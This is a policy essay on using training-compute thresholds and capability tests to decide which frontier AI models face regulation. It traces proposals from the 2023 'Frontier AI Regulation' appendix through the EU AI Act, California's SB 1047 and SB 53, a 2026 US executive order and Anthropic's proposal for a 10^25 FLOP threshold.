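Companies adopted capability thresholds for themselves well before governments did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 set out criteria for deciding when a model's risks were unacceptable. OpenAI now has both kinds of threshold. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* for models subject to the EU AI Act, the company explains that this framework depends on legal compute thresholds, while its older Preparedness Framework, which it uses to manage the most serious risks by its own standards, does not.

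The US government moved to a capability definition on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Trump had revoked the 2023 order, which set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, and his own order contains no compute threshold. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The departments were also to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the deadline at 1 August 2026.

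The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The wording is slightly unclear about whether this means setting the threshold, ruling on each model, or both. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government then choose together. The order describes the arrangement as voluntary and states that this section does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit.

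This avoids some of the objections of 2023. Nobody has to predict a model's abilities before training, because the government gets involved only once there is a model to test, and only in its release. The order also covers only cyber capability, which is easier to test than persuasion because an attack on a test network either works or doesn't. But a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, one of Altman's two examples, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking.

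IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the order, saying it began to build institutions the government would need as AI improved. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes a notable shift from public discussion of AI safety, with its voluntary commitments and published standards, towards testing for national security.

The secrecy has drawn the strongest criticism. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published on 5 August, De Mooy (2026) reported that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. She wrote that the process had run informally in the eight weeks after the order, with no published criteria or defined timelines. About 100 organisations had early access to models, and nobody outside knew how the government had picked them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted release in the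 same period. She also described a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models, which the government caused with an export control order. Customers who depended on those models had no warning and no published way to regain access.

There is good reason for some secrecy. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that test materials are hazardous, because someone could use them to train a model to carry out attacks, and that a published test is easier to cheat on. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but objects that the government has also withheld the categories of ability that trigger designation, the standard of evidence and the procedure. She points out that export controls have long combined classified assessments with published limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, so that companies could work out their obligations.

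De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run finishes, whether the government will review their model. Under the order, a developer can ask the NSA about a model under development, but it can't work out the answer itself or contest it against a published standard. By contrast, it could calculate its planned FLOP in an afternoon. De Mooy still doesn't think compute is a good definition of risk, since developers can stay just under a threshold or add abilities cheaply after the main training run. She suggests keeping the classified tests and adding a public screen, based on either compute or capability, that officials would update as the technology changes. At the time, Congress was considering the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which used a public threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the same figure as the order that Trump had revoked.

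## July 2023: the case that a threshold can be applied before training

Three years before De Mooy called for predictability for developers, Anderljung and colleagues tried to provide it in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* on how to turn "frontier AI" into a legal definition. The white paper listed 24 contributors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, who did not all endorse every claim, according to a note on its first page. They disagreed about the definition, among other points.

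The contributors accepted that the main text's definition, which depended on whether a foundation model could be dangerous, was too imprecise for a binding law. They were optimistic that a precise definition was possible but weren't confident in any particular one. They also expected the set of models that need regulation to change as society got better at defending itself and came to understand the risks.

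### What a legal definition has to do

The appendix lists seven requirements for a definition. The first six come from earlier legal writing, and the appendix adds the last because regulation might cover a model's development as well as its release. It does not rate each option against the list, but its remarks and later experience suggest how well a fixed threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP meets the requirements.

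| Requirement | Meaning | Fixed threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out models that don't need regulating | Covers some harmless large models |
| Not under-inclusive | Covers every model that does need regulating | Misses dangerous models trained with less |
| Precise | Anyone can determine clearly whether a case falls under it | Good, once the law says which operations count |
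| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | Fair, since the rule is simple but the calculation isn't |
| Practicable | Deciding a case takes little effort | Good, since the developer already has the figures |
| Flexible | It can accommodate technical progress | Poor, unless somebody can change the number |
| Determinable ex ante | Developers can tell whether a planned model is covered | Good, except close to the threshold |

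The last requirement matters most if the law regulates development. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the most dangerous AI work might eventually need a government licence, which could cover release, development or both. They compared a release licence to the approval of a medicine. Under a release licence, as Heim had observed a month earlier, the regulator would have a finished model to examine.

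They argued that a release licence might not be enough because thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers also let their own staff use new models, and hire crowdworkers to test them, well before public release. Some models might never be sold, because the developer uses them to create intellectual property and sells that instead.

Some activities require a licence at the development stage, though this is less common than requiring one for sale. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, pass a security assessment and accept inspections.

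A development licence for AI might require a company to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. The company therefore needs to know before training starts whether these duties apply. Suppose a law required strong security only for models that can design new pathogens, and tests on day 90 of a 100-day training run showed that a developer's model could do so. A thief who had copied the model on day 89 would already have most of what the law was meant to protect. To avoid this problem, Anderljung and colleagues suggested defining regulated models by how a company develops them (the data, algorithms and compute) instead of by what the finished models can do.

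A compute threshold can be applied before training, which is a strong argument against using a capability test to trigger duties during training. This argument doesn't favor compute over other inputs, because a developer also knows its budget, number of chips and type of data in advance. Executive Order 14110 used data as well as compute, with a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The case for choosing compute over the other inputs also depends on the claims that compute is easy to count and correlates with capability.

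### The options in the appendix

One option was for an expert regulator to write a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as the technology changed. The regulator could learn from experience, but the list would not tell a developer whether a planned model was covered. It might also be too rigid for such a fast-moving field. Anderljung and colleagues also worried about "regulatory creep", in which officials gradually extend the list and overburden developers. A legislature could limit this by stating what the regulator must consider, such as the scale and probability of the harm that a capability would cause. The group expected such estimates to be extremely difficult and contentious.

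The second option was to cover any foundation model trained with more than, say, $10^{26}$ FLOP. That figure was chosen because it was probably more than anyone had used to train a model at the time. Restricting the rule to foundation models would exempt a huge model trained only on weather records, but the legislature would have to define a foundation model. The appendix suggests requiring broad training data, such as a large collection of web pages, or listing particular designs and behaviours, but notes that none of these definitions is fully satisfying.

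Anderljung and colleagues argued that a compute threshold is simple and objective, can be determined before training, and correlates with a developer's ability to pay for compliance. They also argued that compute correlates with the breadth and depth of a foundation model's capabilities, and so probably with the chance that some of them are dangerous. But they noted that better algorithms would make models below the threshold more capable each year, and suggested that a formula could lower the threshold over time. Another company could also take an openly released model just below the threshold and train it further.

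The correlation doesn't show where to put the threshold. In the paper's view, no broadly capable model yet seemed to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so there was no example from which to estimate how much compute such a model would take. $10^{26}$ was roughly where experience with existing models ended. Dangerous abilities might appear at that point, at a hundred times as much compute, or never.

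The third option follows more directly from this. If testers have shown that a model is safe, any model likely to perform worse should be safe too, so regulation need only cover models likely to perform better. Each new model that passes its tests automatically narrows the set of models that need scrutiny.

It is hard to tell in advance which of two models will be more capable. Suppose model A is known to be safe, and a developer plans model B with less compute and less data but a new, more efficient algorithm. B might still be more capable than A. A regulator would have to separate trivial differences between the two from important ones, and the information needed for that might be highly sensitive and hard to interpret. An early version of SB 1047, a Californian bill on large AI models, relied on a similar comparison. According to *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, it gave easier treatment to a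 model if its developer projected that it would score lower on benchmarks than an existing model outside the bill's scope and have no greater capabilities. The legal test therefore depended partly on the developer's own forecast, which would be hard for anyone else to check.

Compute can also be used to compare a new model with earlier ones. Among the safety standards in the main text, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability. They suggested that a standard could define a large jump as a multiple of the compute used for the biggest model known to be safe. If that model had taken $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the permitted multiple were four, the next model could use up to $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, with some allowance for better algorithms. The threshold would rise after each successful test.

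The paper makes no definite recommendation among these options. Some of its authors would have preferred to define frontier development by its novelty, as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. This definition could be applied by covering models that use more compute than any already released, without first deciding whether a model was likely to be dangerous. In 2023, a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would have covered the same models whether the definition was based on danger or novelty. The definitions would later cover different models, because a model trained with that much compute would stop being novel once several companies had released one, though it might still be dangerous.

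### Who can afford to comply

The appendix also uses $10^{26}$ FLOP as an exemption. Anderljung and colleagues expected any definition to cover too many models, so they thought it important to state clearly which ones fell outside it. A blanket exemption for models below this threshold would reassure small companies and academics, whose models would contribute very little to the overall risk.

Exempting models trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP is a weaker rule than regulating every model above that threshold, though people often treat the two as one proposal. Under the stronger rule, compute alone determines which models are regulated, whereas an exemption leaves a regulator to decide which of the larger models to cover, using any criterion. The exemption is easier to defend because it depends only on the claim that small models are unlikely to be dangerous, so Anderljung and colleagues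 did not need to claim that large models were dangerous.

At 2023 prices, the estimated cost of a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run was nearly or more than $100 million in compute alone. A company that can pay this can presumably afford testing and security staff. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence published in late 2024, calls thresholds "the best tool we have to reduce the burden of AI regulation". It replied to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had questioned whether the number of computations should decide which models to regulate when the state could evaluate their actual risks. Without an exemption, start-ups would have to pay for those evaluations too.

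A fixed compute threshold can reach smaller developers as chips improve. Heim and Koessler report that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continues, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 will cost about $50 million after two years and $10 million after seven. They estimate that training at the European threshold of $10^{25}$ operations cost $7 million in 2024, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A start-up might raise that much from investors and still struggle to pay for a large compliance team.

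California's legislators responded by adding a cost test to SB 1047. The bill had covered any model trained with at least $10^{26}$ FLOP, as well as models expected to match what that much compute would have achieved in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, described amendments that instead required a model to use more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Removing the capability alternative made the bill much easier to apply in advance, but the cost test makes the compute threshold rise as computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million buys about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If prices kept falling at the usual rate, it would buy about $2.9 \times 10^{26}$ two years later, so a model trained with twice the compute of the original threshold would be exempt.

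Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, kept the compute threshold and added a test of company size. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, one amendment set the minimum at $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By the time of Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, the figure for "large frontier developers" was $500 million, counting revenue from all of a company's business. The newsletter points out that economists generally dislike such thresholds because two companies doing the same thing face different costs.

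Revenue can understate a company's ability to pay for compliance. A new AI company with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and still count as small by revenue. For a company like this, compute is a better indicator of ability to pay than revenue, and it is also more closely related to the risk, which Anderljung and colleagues' compute threshold was meant to track.

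### From licences to a filter

In October 2023, Helen Toner and Timothy Fist discussed how to define regulated models in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, an essay that drew on a summer of workshops with supporters and sceptics of regulation. Toner worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board. Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, was also a listed contributor to the July white paper.

Toner and Fist thought people were using "frontier AI" in two senses. Some meant models at or beyond the current state of the art, a group that changes as the field advances. Others meant any model above a certain level of risk, which over time would include models far behind the best. Anderljung and colleagues had used the second sense. Toner and Fist considered the first more practical, because governments knew little about what the newest models could do and needed to learn. The dissenting authors in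 July had held a similar view.

Their preference affected which duties they recommended. They thought it was too early to require licences for training models or to set rules for testing them, because good practice barely existed and few officials had the expertise. They wanted to begin with a registry, in which developers would tell the government about planned and completed models, including their training compute, data, test results and security. If a model was misclassified, the company would only have to do some extra paperwork, whereas a licensing system could stop its training run.

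Toner and Fist also argued that attaching strict duties to a compute threshold would make the measurement less reliable, because companies would have a strong incentive to find creative ways of counting. They suggested combining compute with other criteria, such as benchmark scores, energy cost and number of users. The law could set a very high compute threshold and use these criteria to bring in extra models. Or it could cover many models and let companies show that they deserve an exemption, as American copyright law protects websites from liability if they remove infringing material on request.

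The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold, and lets a provider above it argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler approved of the second provision because compute is a crude measure and the provision corrects its errors. Their general rule in 2024 was that the less accurately a measure tracks risk, the cheaper to meet and easier to reverse the duties attached to it should be. A developer planning a very large run might therefore have to secure the model from the start, and could relax the security later if tests showed that the model was harmless. This addresses the problem of a model stolen on day 89 without making compute the permanent basis for how the government treats the model.

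Between July 2023 and 2024, advocates gave the compute threshold a smaller role. In the white paper, it could have determined who needed permission to train a model. Heim and Koessler used it mainly to determine who had to report and run tests, so its errors mattered less.

They also found that the AI Act mixes the two meanings of "frontier". It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, which suggests a group that changes over time, but it attaches a fixed compute threshold to them. In July 2024, only one model available in the EU had been officially reported above $10^{25}$ FLOP, though outside estimates added several others. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed a threshold of this kind by the end of 2028. Most of those could not be among the most advanced.

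A regulator can change a fixed threshold if the law allows it, as the AI Act allows the Commission to do. LawAI, a legal research group, warned California that legislatures tend to leave out such powers unless someone campaigns for them, and pointed to the final draft of SB 1047 as an example.

### Is the number really known in advance?

Developers know roughly how much compute pre-training will use before it begins. They settle the size of the model and the amount of text in advance because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the final total isn't certain until the run ends, but they thought financial and technical planning made the estimate good enough.

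European regulators now rely on being able to apply a threshold before training. The European Commission (2025) told providers that were only planning a model above the threshold, to be sold after 2 August 2025, to notify the Commission within two weeks of that date. Freshfields, a law firm, advises that a provider may have to notify before training ends if it can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold.

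The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept an error of up to 30 per cent of the reported estimate, partly because a provider may have to make the estimate before training is complete. A provider that reports $x$ could have an actual total anywhere from $0.7x$ to $1.3x$. For the European threshold this leaves a zone of doubt:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{1.3} \approx 7.7 \times 10^{24} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{10^{25}}{0.7} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{25}$$

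A developer planning a training run of $10^{24}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP knows which side of the threshold it will fall on, but one planning $9 \times 10^{24}$ can't be sure and might reasonably notify to be safe.

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute, partly because scaling laws describe its effect and there was no comparable evidence for a combined total. In the largest ordinary case they knew of, fine-tuning had used about 14 per cent as much compute as pre-training. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they wanted regulators to allow for this by lowering the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten. This approach keeps the compute figure easy to know in advance, but it assumes that post-training won't let a model skip several generations.

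Epoch AI challenged that assumption in a 2025 newsletter written with policy staff at Google DeepMind. Pre-training had accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, but reasoning models had reduced that share. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, assuming that OpenAI had built o1 from GPT-4o. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. The additional training had probably taken less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI thought that the same amount of compute used for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

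A second example is cleaner because it follows one model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, and its score on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad rose from 10 to 71 per cent. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

Compute for reasoning training was also growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. If a model's reinforcement learning used a tenth as much compute as its pre-training, and both kept growing at those rates, reinforcement learning would use more compute than pre-training within eight months. That pace can't last long, but it makes leaving post-training out of the total much harder to justify. However, the full total is less predictable than pre-training compute alone, because a developer can decide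 late in a project to continue reinforcement learning if it is working well.

The Commission gives examples of its general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Compute used for | Must a provider count it? | Commission's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes | It contributes to capabilities |
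| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | Yes | The provider needed all the samples to pick the best |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges or builds on | Yes | None beyond the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may look the same as other public data |
| Safety tests and other diagnosis | No | They don't improve the model |
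| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through lessons people learn |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | None |
| Training reward models | No | None |

The threshold counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. The American export rule of 2022 instead multiplied a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, a method under which lower-precision operations count for less.

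The exclusion of parent models is hard to reconcile with the general rule. In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the teacher's training contributes to what the student can do. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. If a developer achieved the same ratio with a teacher trained on $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the student would take $6 \times 10^{24}$ to train, which is below the European threshold. The teacher would be far above it, but the duties concern models that a company intends to put on the market, and a developer might keep the teacher for internal use.

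The rule on synthetic data could still bring the student in. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a teacher with a trillion active parameters that writes ten trillion tokens of training text performs

$$2 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{13} = 2 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, twice the threshold. Under the guidelines the student's developer has to count this if the text stays private. If the developer publishes the text, the wording suggests that it need not count any of it, although the student learns exactly the same things. Most companies would be reluctant to give their competitors such a dataset, but the example shows that a total can depend on accounting choices as well as on how much a model has learned.

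The Commission also leaves out the substantial compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers credited reward models with part of the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Counting post-training compute also raises Heim and Koessler's worry again about the many companies that fine-tune someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, so nearly all of them can avoid careful measurement. But R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the original model's training, so an outside company could make a comparable improvement to an existing model without taking on a provider's duties.

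Epoch AI accepted much of the ex ante argument despite these problems. It wrote that compute is roughly allocated before training, that auditors can check it afterwards, and that regulators can compare it across companies. It also expected the most capable models to keep appearing among those with the largest compute budgets, as a filter requires. It mainly doubted whether regulators could fix the measure by changing the threshold. That would work if the only change were more efficient pre-training algorithms. Reasoning training, distillation and reward models were harder to allow for, because nobody yet knew how much capability a given amount of compute added in each of them, or how they affected one another.

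## 2023: the objection that algorithms need less compute each year

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year, and the models just below a fixed threshold become more dangerous. Hardly anyone disputes this problem. Epoch AI thought a regulator could correct for better pre-training algorithms by moving the threshold, but the regulator would still have to decide whether to move it down or up.

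Advocates of thresholds raised this objection themselves. In the main text of their July 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues described a very large amount of compute as only an initial way to identify models that might be at the state of the art. They wanted the definition to include other features over time, because developers can also reach the state of the art with high-quality data and new algorithmic ideas. They also expected that once testers had found a dangerous system, regulators could identify later training runs likely to produce the same abilities, even if those runs were no longer at the frontier.

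A single idea can make a large difference. By the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted at DeepMind, the cheapest way to match Gopher's loss is to train about 16 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.63 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.31 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{23}$$

Less than four months after publishing Gopher, DeepMind published a method that reached the same prediction error with a quarter of the compute. Any developer could use it from then on.

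### How fast the requirement falls

Two estimates of the general rate existed by July 2023, both from image recognition. The earlier one came from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Tom Brown and Danny Hernandez, who had co-written OpenAI's *AI and compute*. Hernandez and Brown calculated how much compute developers needed in later years to match the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. The requirement fell faster in other fields. Three years after a well-known translation system appeared, a Transformer beat it with 61 times less compute.

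AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, so this method shows how quickly the compute needed for an old capability falls. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a statistical model to more than a hundred image classifiers to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of more compute and data. They found that better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

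Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using more than 200 results on two tests of next-word prediction. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold fall each year. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated a faster fall of about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

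If a capability takes $C_0$ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

The table applies this to a capability that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today.

| Estimate | Halving time | Yearly factor $g$ | Needed after three years (FLOP) | Range after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 16 months | 1.7 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | none given |
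| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | 9 months | 2.5 | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | $2 \times 10^{23}$ to $4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 8 months | about 3 | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | $7 \times 10^{23}$ to $2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 4.6 months | about 6 | $5 \times 10^{23}$ | $8 \times 10^{20}$ to $10^{26}$ |

On the slowest of the central estimates, training a model with this capability would still take more compute than the European threshold of $10^{25}$ after three years. On the fastest, it would take less than twice GPT-3's compute. The ends of Epoch AI's range are of little use for policy. At a factor of 1, the compute needed stays the same, and at a factor of 50, a single A100 chip running at 30 per cent of its peak speed could train the model in about 100 days. The three older estimates cover only the period before reasoning models appeared, so they leave out the gains from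 training models to reason.

A more basic doubt is that small models may not gain as much from better algorithms as large ones do. Ho and colleagues had found that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from small models and measured the loss in performance, but this explained less than a factor of ten. Most of the gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. They concluded that algorithms for small models had improved far more slowly than people had assumed. If so, the table exaggerates how quickly developers with little compute can reach a dangerous capability.

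### Who benefits from better algorithms

Pilz, Heim and Brown examined how falling compute requirements affect competition between developers in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (November 2023). They considered better algorithms and cheaper chips together, since both lower the cost of reaching a given performance, and described two effects. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given capability. The *performance effect* is that every developer, including the richest, gets a more capable model for the same money.

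Suppose one company can afford $10^{26}$ FLOP for a training run, another can afford $10^{24}$, and some dangerous ability takes $10^{26}$ FLOP with today's algorithms. The large company can build a model with that ability now. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, the small company can build one in about 4.2 years. By then, the large company's $10^{26}$ FLOP will be equivalent to $10^{28}$ FLOP today, so it will have moved on to abilities that nobody has tested. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, the small company needs only 2.6 years, but the large company's compute budget is still a hundred times larger.

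Cheaper chips shorten the delay. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chip prices keep falling at the usual rate, a capability that cost $70 million to reach in 2024 would cost about $1 million in 2027.

Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded from the two effects that it is most important for the largest investors in compute to test their models and share what they learn, because they usually reach new capabilities first. They also argued that governments should expect the same capabilities to spread afterwards, and should use the delay to build defences or intervene in the spread.

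The order could differ if a small company discovered a much better algorithm and kept it secret, although it would need a hundredfold improvement to close the gap in the example. A large company can also keep its discoveries secret, and then the small one catches up more slowly.

### Lower the threshold or raise it

The access effect is a reason to lower the threshold. If models became dangerous at $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2023, a law meant to cover the same danger three years later would need a threshold of about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, assuming the compute needed falls threefold each year. The formula that Anderljung and colleagues suggested would make this adjustment automatically.

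The performance effect is a reason to raise the threshold. Regulators worried about abilities that no one has seen before should look at the largest training runs. With pre-training compute growing fourfold a year, a threshold set at the frontier of $10^{26}$ FLOP would have to rise to $6.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP after three years to stay there, about 1,700 times higher than the decaying threshold.

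In 2025, Kumar and Manning estimated how many models different thresholds would cover. They considered fixed thresholds and a *relative threshold*, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. They made no forecast for a decaying threshold, but its level is easy to calculate.

| Threshold | Position at the end of 2028 | Forecast number of models |
|---|---|---|
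| Fixed at $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ | 103 to 306 in total |
| Fixed at $10^{26}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ | 45 to 148 in total |
| Relative: a tenth of the largest run so far | Depends on the largest run | 14 to 16 new ones a year, 2025 to 2028 |
| Decaying: $10^{26}$ in July 2023, falling threefold a year | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ | No forecast, but more than at $10^{25}$ |

By the end of 2028 the decaying threshold would be below GPT-3's training compute, so it would cover models that universities can train and that testers have long since found harmless. The threshold also depends heavily on the assumed rate of decline. After three years, it would be eight times higher if the legislature had assumed a threefold fall each year rather than a sixfold one.

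A relative threshold keeps a regulator's workload steady, whereas Kumar and Manning expected a fixed one to cover a growing number of new models each year. But a relative threshold requires somebody to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret, and it lets one company's decision change every other company's duties. For example, if the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and the largest run grows from $10^{27}$ to $10^{28}$ FLOP, the rule stops covering models between $10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP, even though they are as dangerous as before.

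California's legislature cut a clause from SB 1047 that would have covered models expected to match one trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024. The clause was a kind of decaying threshold. As algorithms improved, models trained with less and less compute would have met the test, and nobody would have had to choose a rate in advance. But developers and officials would have had to argue about which models were equivalent, which a FLOP count was supposed to avoid.

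The better remedy depends on what testers have found. While no model has a dangerous ability, a falling threshold has no known ability to track, and a threshold that follows the frontier puts testing where surprises are most likely. Once a model turns out to be dangerous, regulators can start a falling threshold at its training compute, and use the rate of fall to estimate roughly when other developers will be able to build an equivalent model. A law could use both thresholds with different duties, such as testing for new abilities at the frontier and safeguards against one known ability below it. Anderljung and colleagues' discussion of runs behind the state of the art suggests a similar approach, though they didn't develop it.

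### Claude models below $10^{26}$

In late 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who had co-written the 2020 scaling-laws paper, said that most of that year's Claude models had used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Probably no developer had reached that figure by July 2023. Anthropic was one of the companies that the proposal had been about.

The objection implied that this would happen. If one of these models took $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and algorithms had improved threefold a year since July 2023, training it with the methods of that time would have taken about $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Even with the 16-month halving time of Hernandez and Brown, the figure would be $3 \times 10^{26}$. Either way, a model below the threshold would be well beyond what Anderljung and colleagues had in mind when they offered $10^{26}$ as an example.

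McCandlish's statement is weaker evidence than it looks because he gave neither totals nor an accounting method. "Most" would still be true if the smaller models were below the threshold and the most capable ones were above it. His count may also leave out reinforcement learning, synthetic data or the training of a larger model that Anthropic distilled into a smaller one. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the fact, since it was asking for a lower threshold.

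The claim covers only 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed pre-training of a more powerful generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That generation may well cross $10^{26}$ operations.

### The proposal for $10^{25}$

Anthropic proposes a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP for large developers, the same number as in the EU's AI Act. This tenfold cut from the original example makes up for about 25 months of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, or 15 months at sixfold. A threshold that fell threefold a year from July 2023 would have reached about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by December 2026, more than three years later. The proposal therefore restores only part of what the original example covered, and that gain will disappear in a couple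 of years unless somebody keeps lowering the threshold.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the proposed $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold on 30 November, after Amodei had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said it was about 100 times below the $10^{27}$ FLOP associated with leading models. He argued that it would subject smaller firms and independent developers to rules meant for advanced systems, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily.

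Sacks measures the threshold against today's frontier, but a threshold that holds capability constant has to fall further behind the frontier every year. A 100-fold gap is expected if the law is meant to cover abilities that were new a few years ago, and is a mistake only if the law is meant to cover the newest ones.

His figure of $10^{27}$ is also hard to reconcile with McCandlish's disclosure. Both could be right if a few models, at Anthropic or elsewhere, are far larger than the rest, or if the two men count different operations. Neither has published the figures needed to settle the question.

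His argument about cost is stronger. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024. The original argument for exempting smaller models relied on a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP costing about $100 million. Based on Kumar and Manning's forecasts, a threshold of $10^{25}$ would cover roughly twice as many models by the end of 2028 as one of $10^{26}$.

But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers, and the EconoTimes report of Sacks's remarks does not mention that limit. California's SB 53 already uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every developer above the compute threshold must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also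 publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. If a federal law put all its duties on companies of that size, a start-up that trained a model at $10^{25}$ FLOP would have no duties under it, and most of Sacks's objection would no longer apply.

A size limit creates a different problem because it leaves out smaller developers. The main reason to lower a threshold is the access effect, in which these developers gain abilities that only the leaders had before. A threshold of $10^{25}$ for large companies does cover those companies' own efficient models, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that there are many such models. In SB 53's findings, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future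 pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

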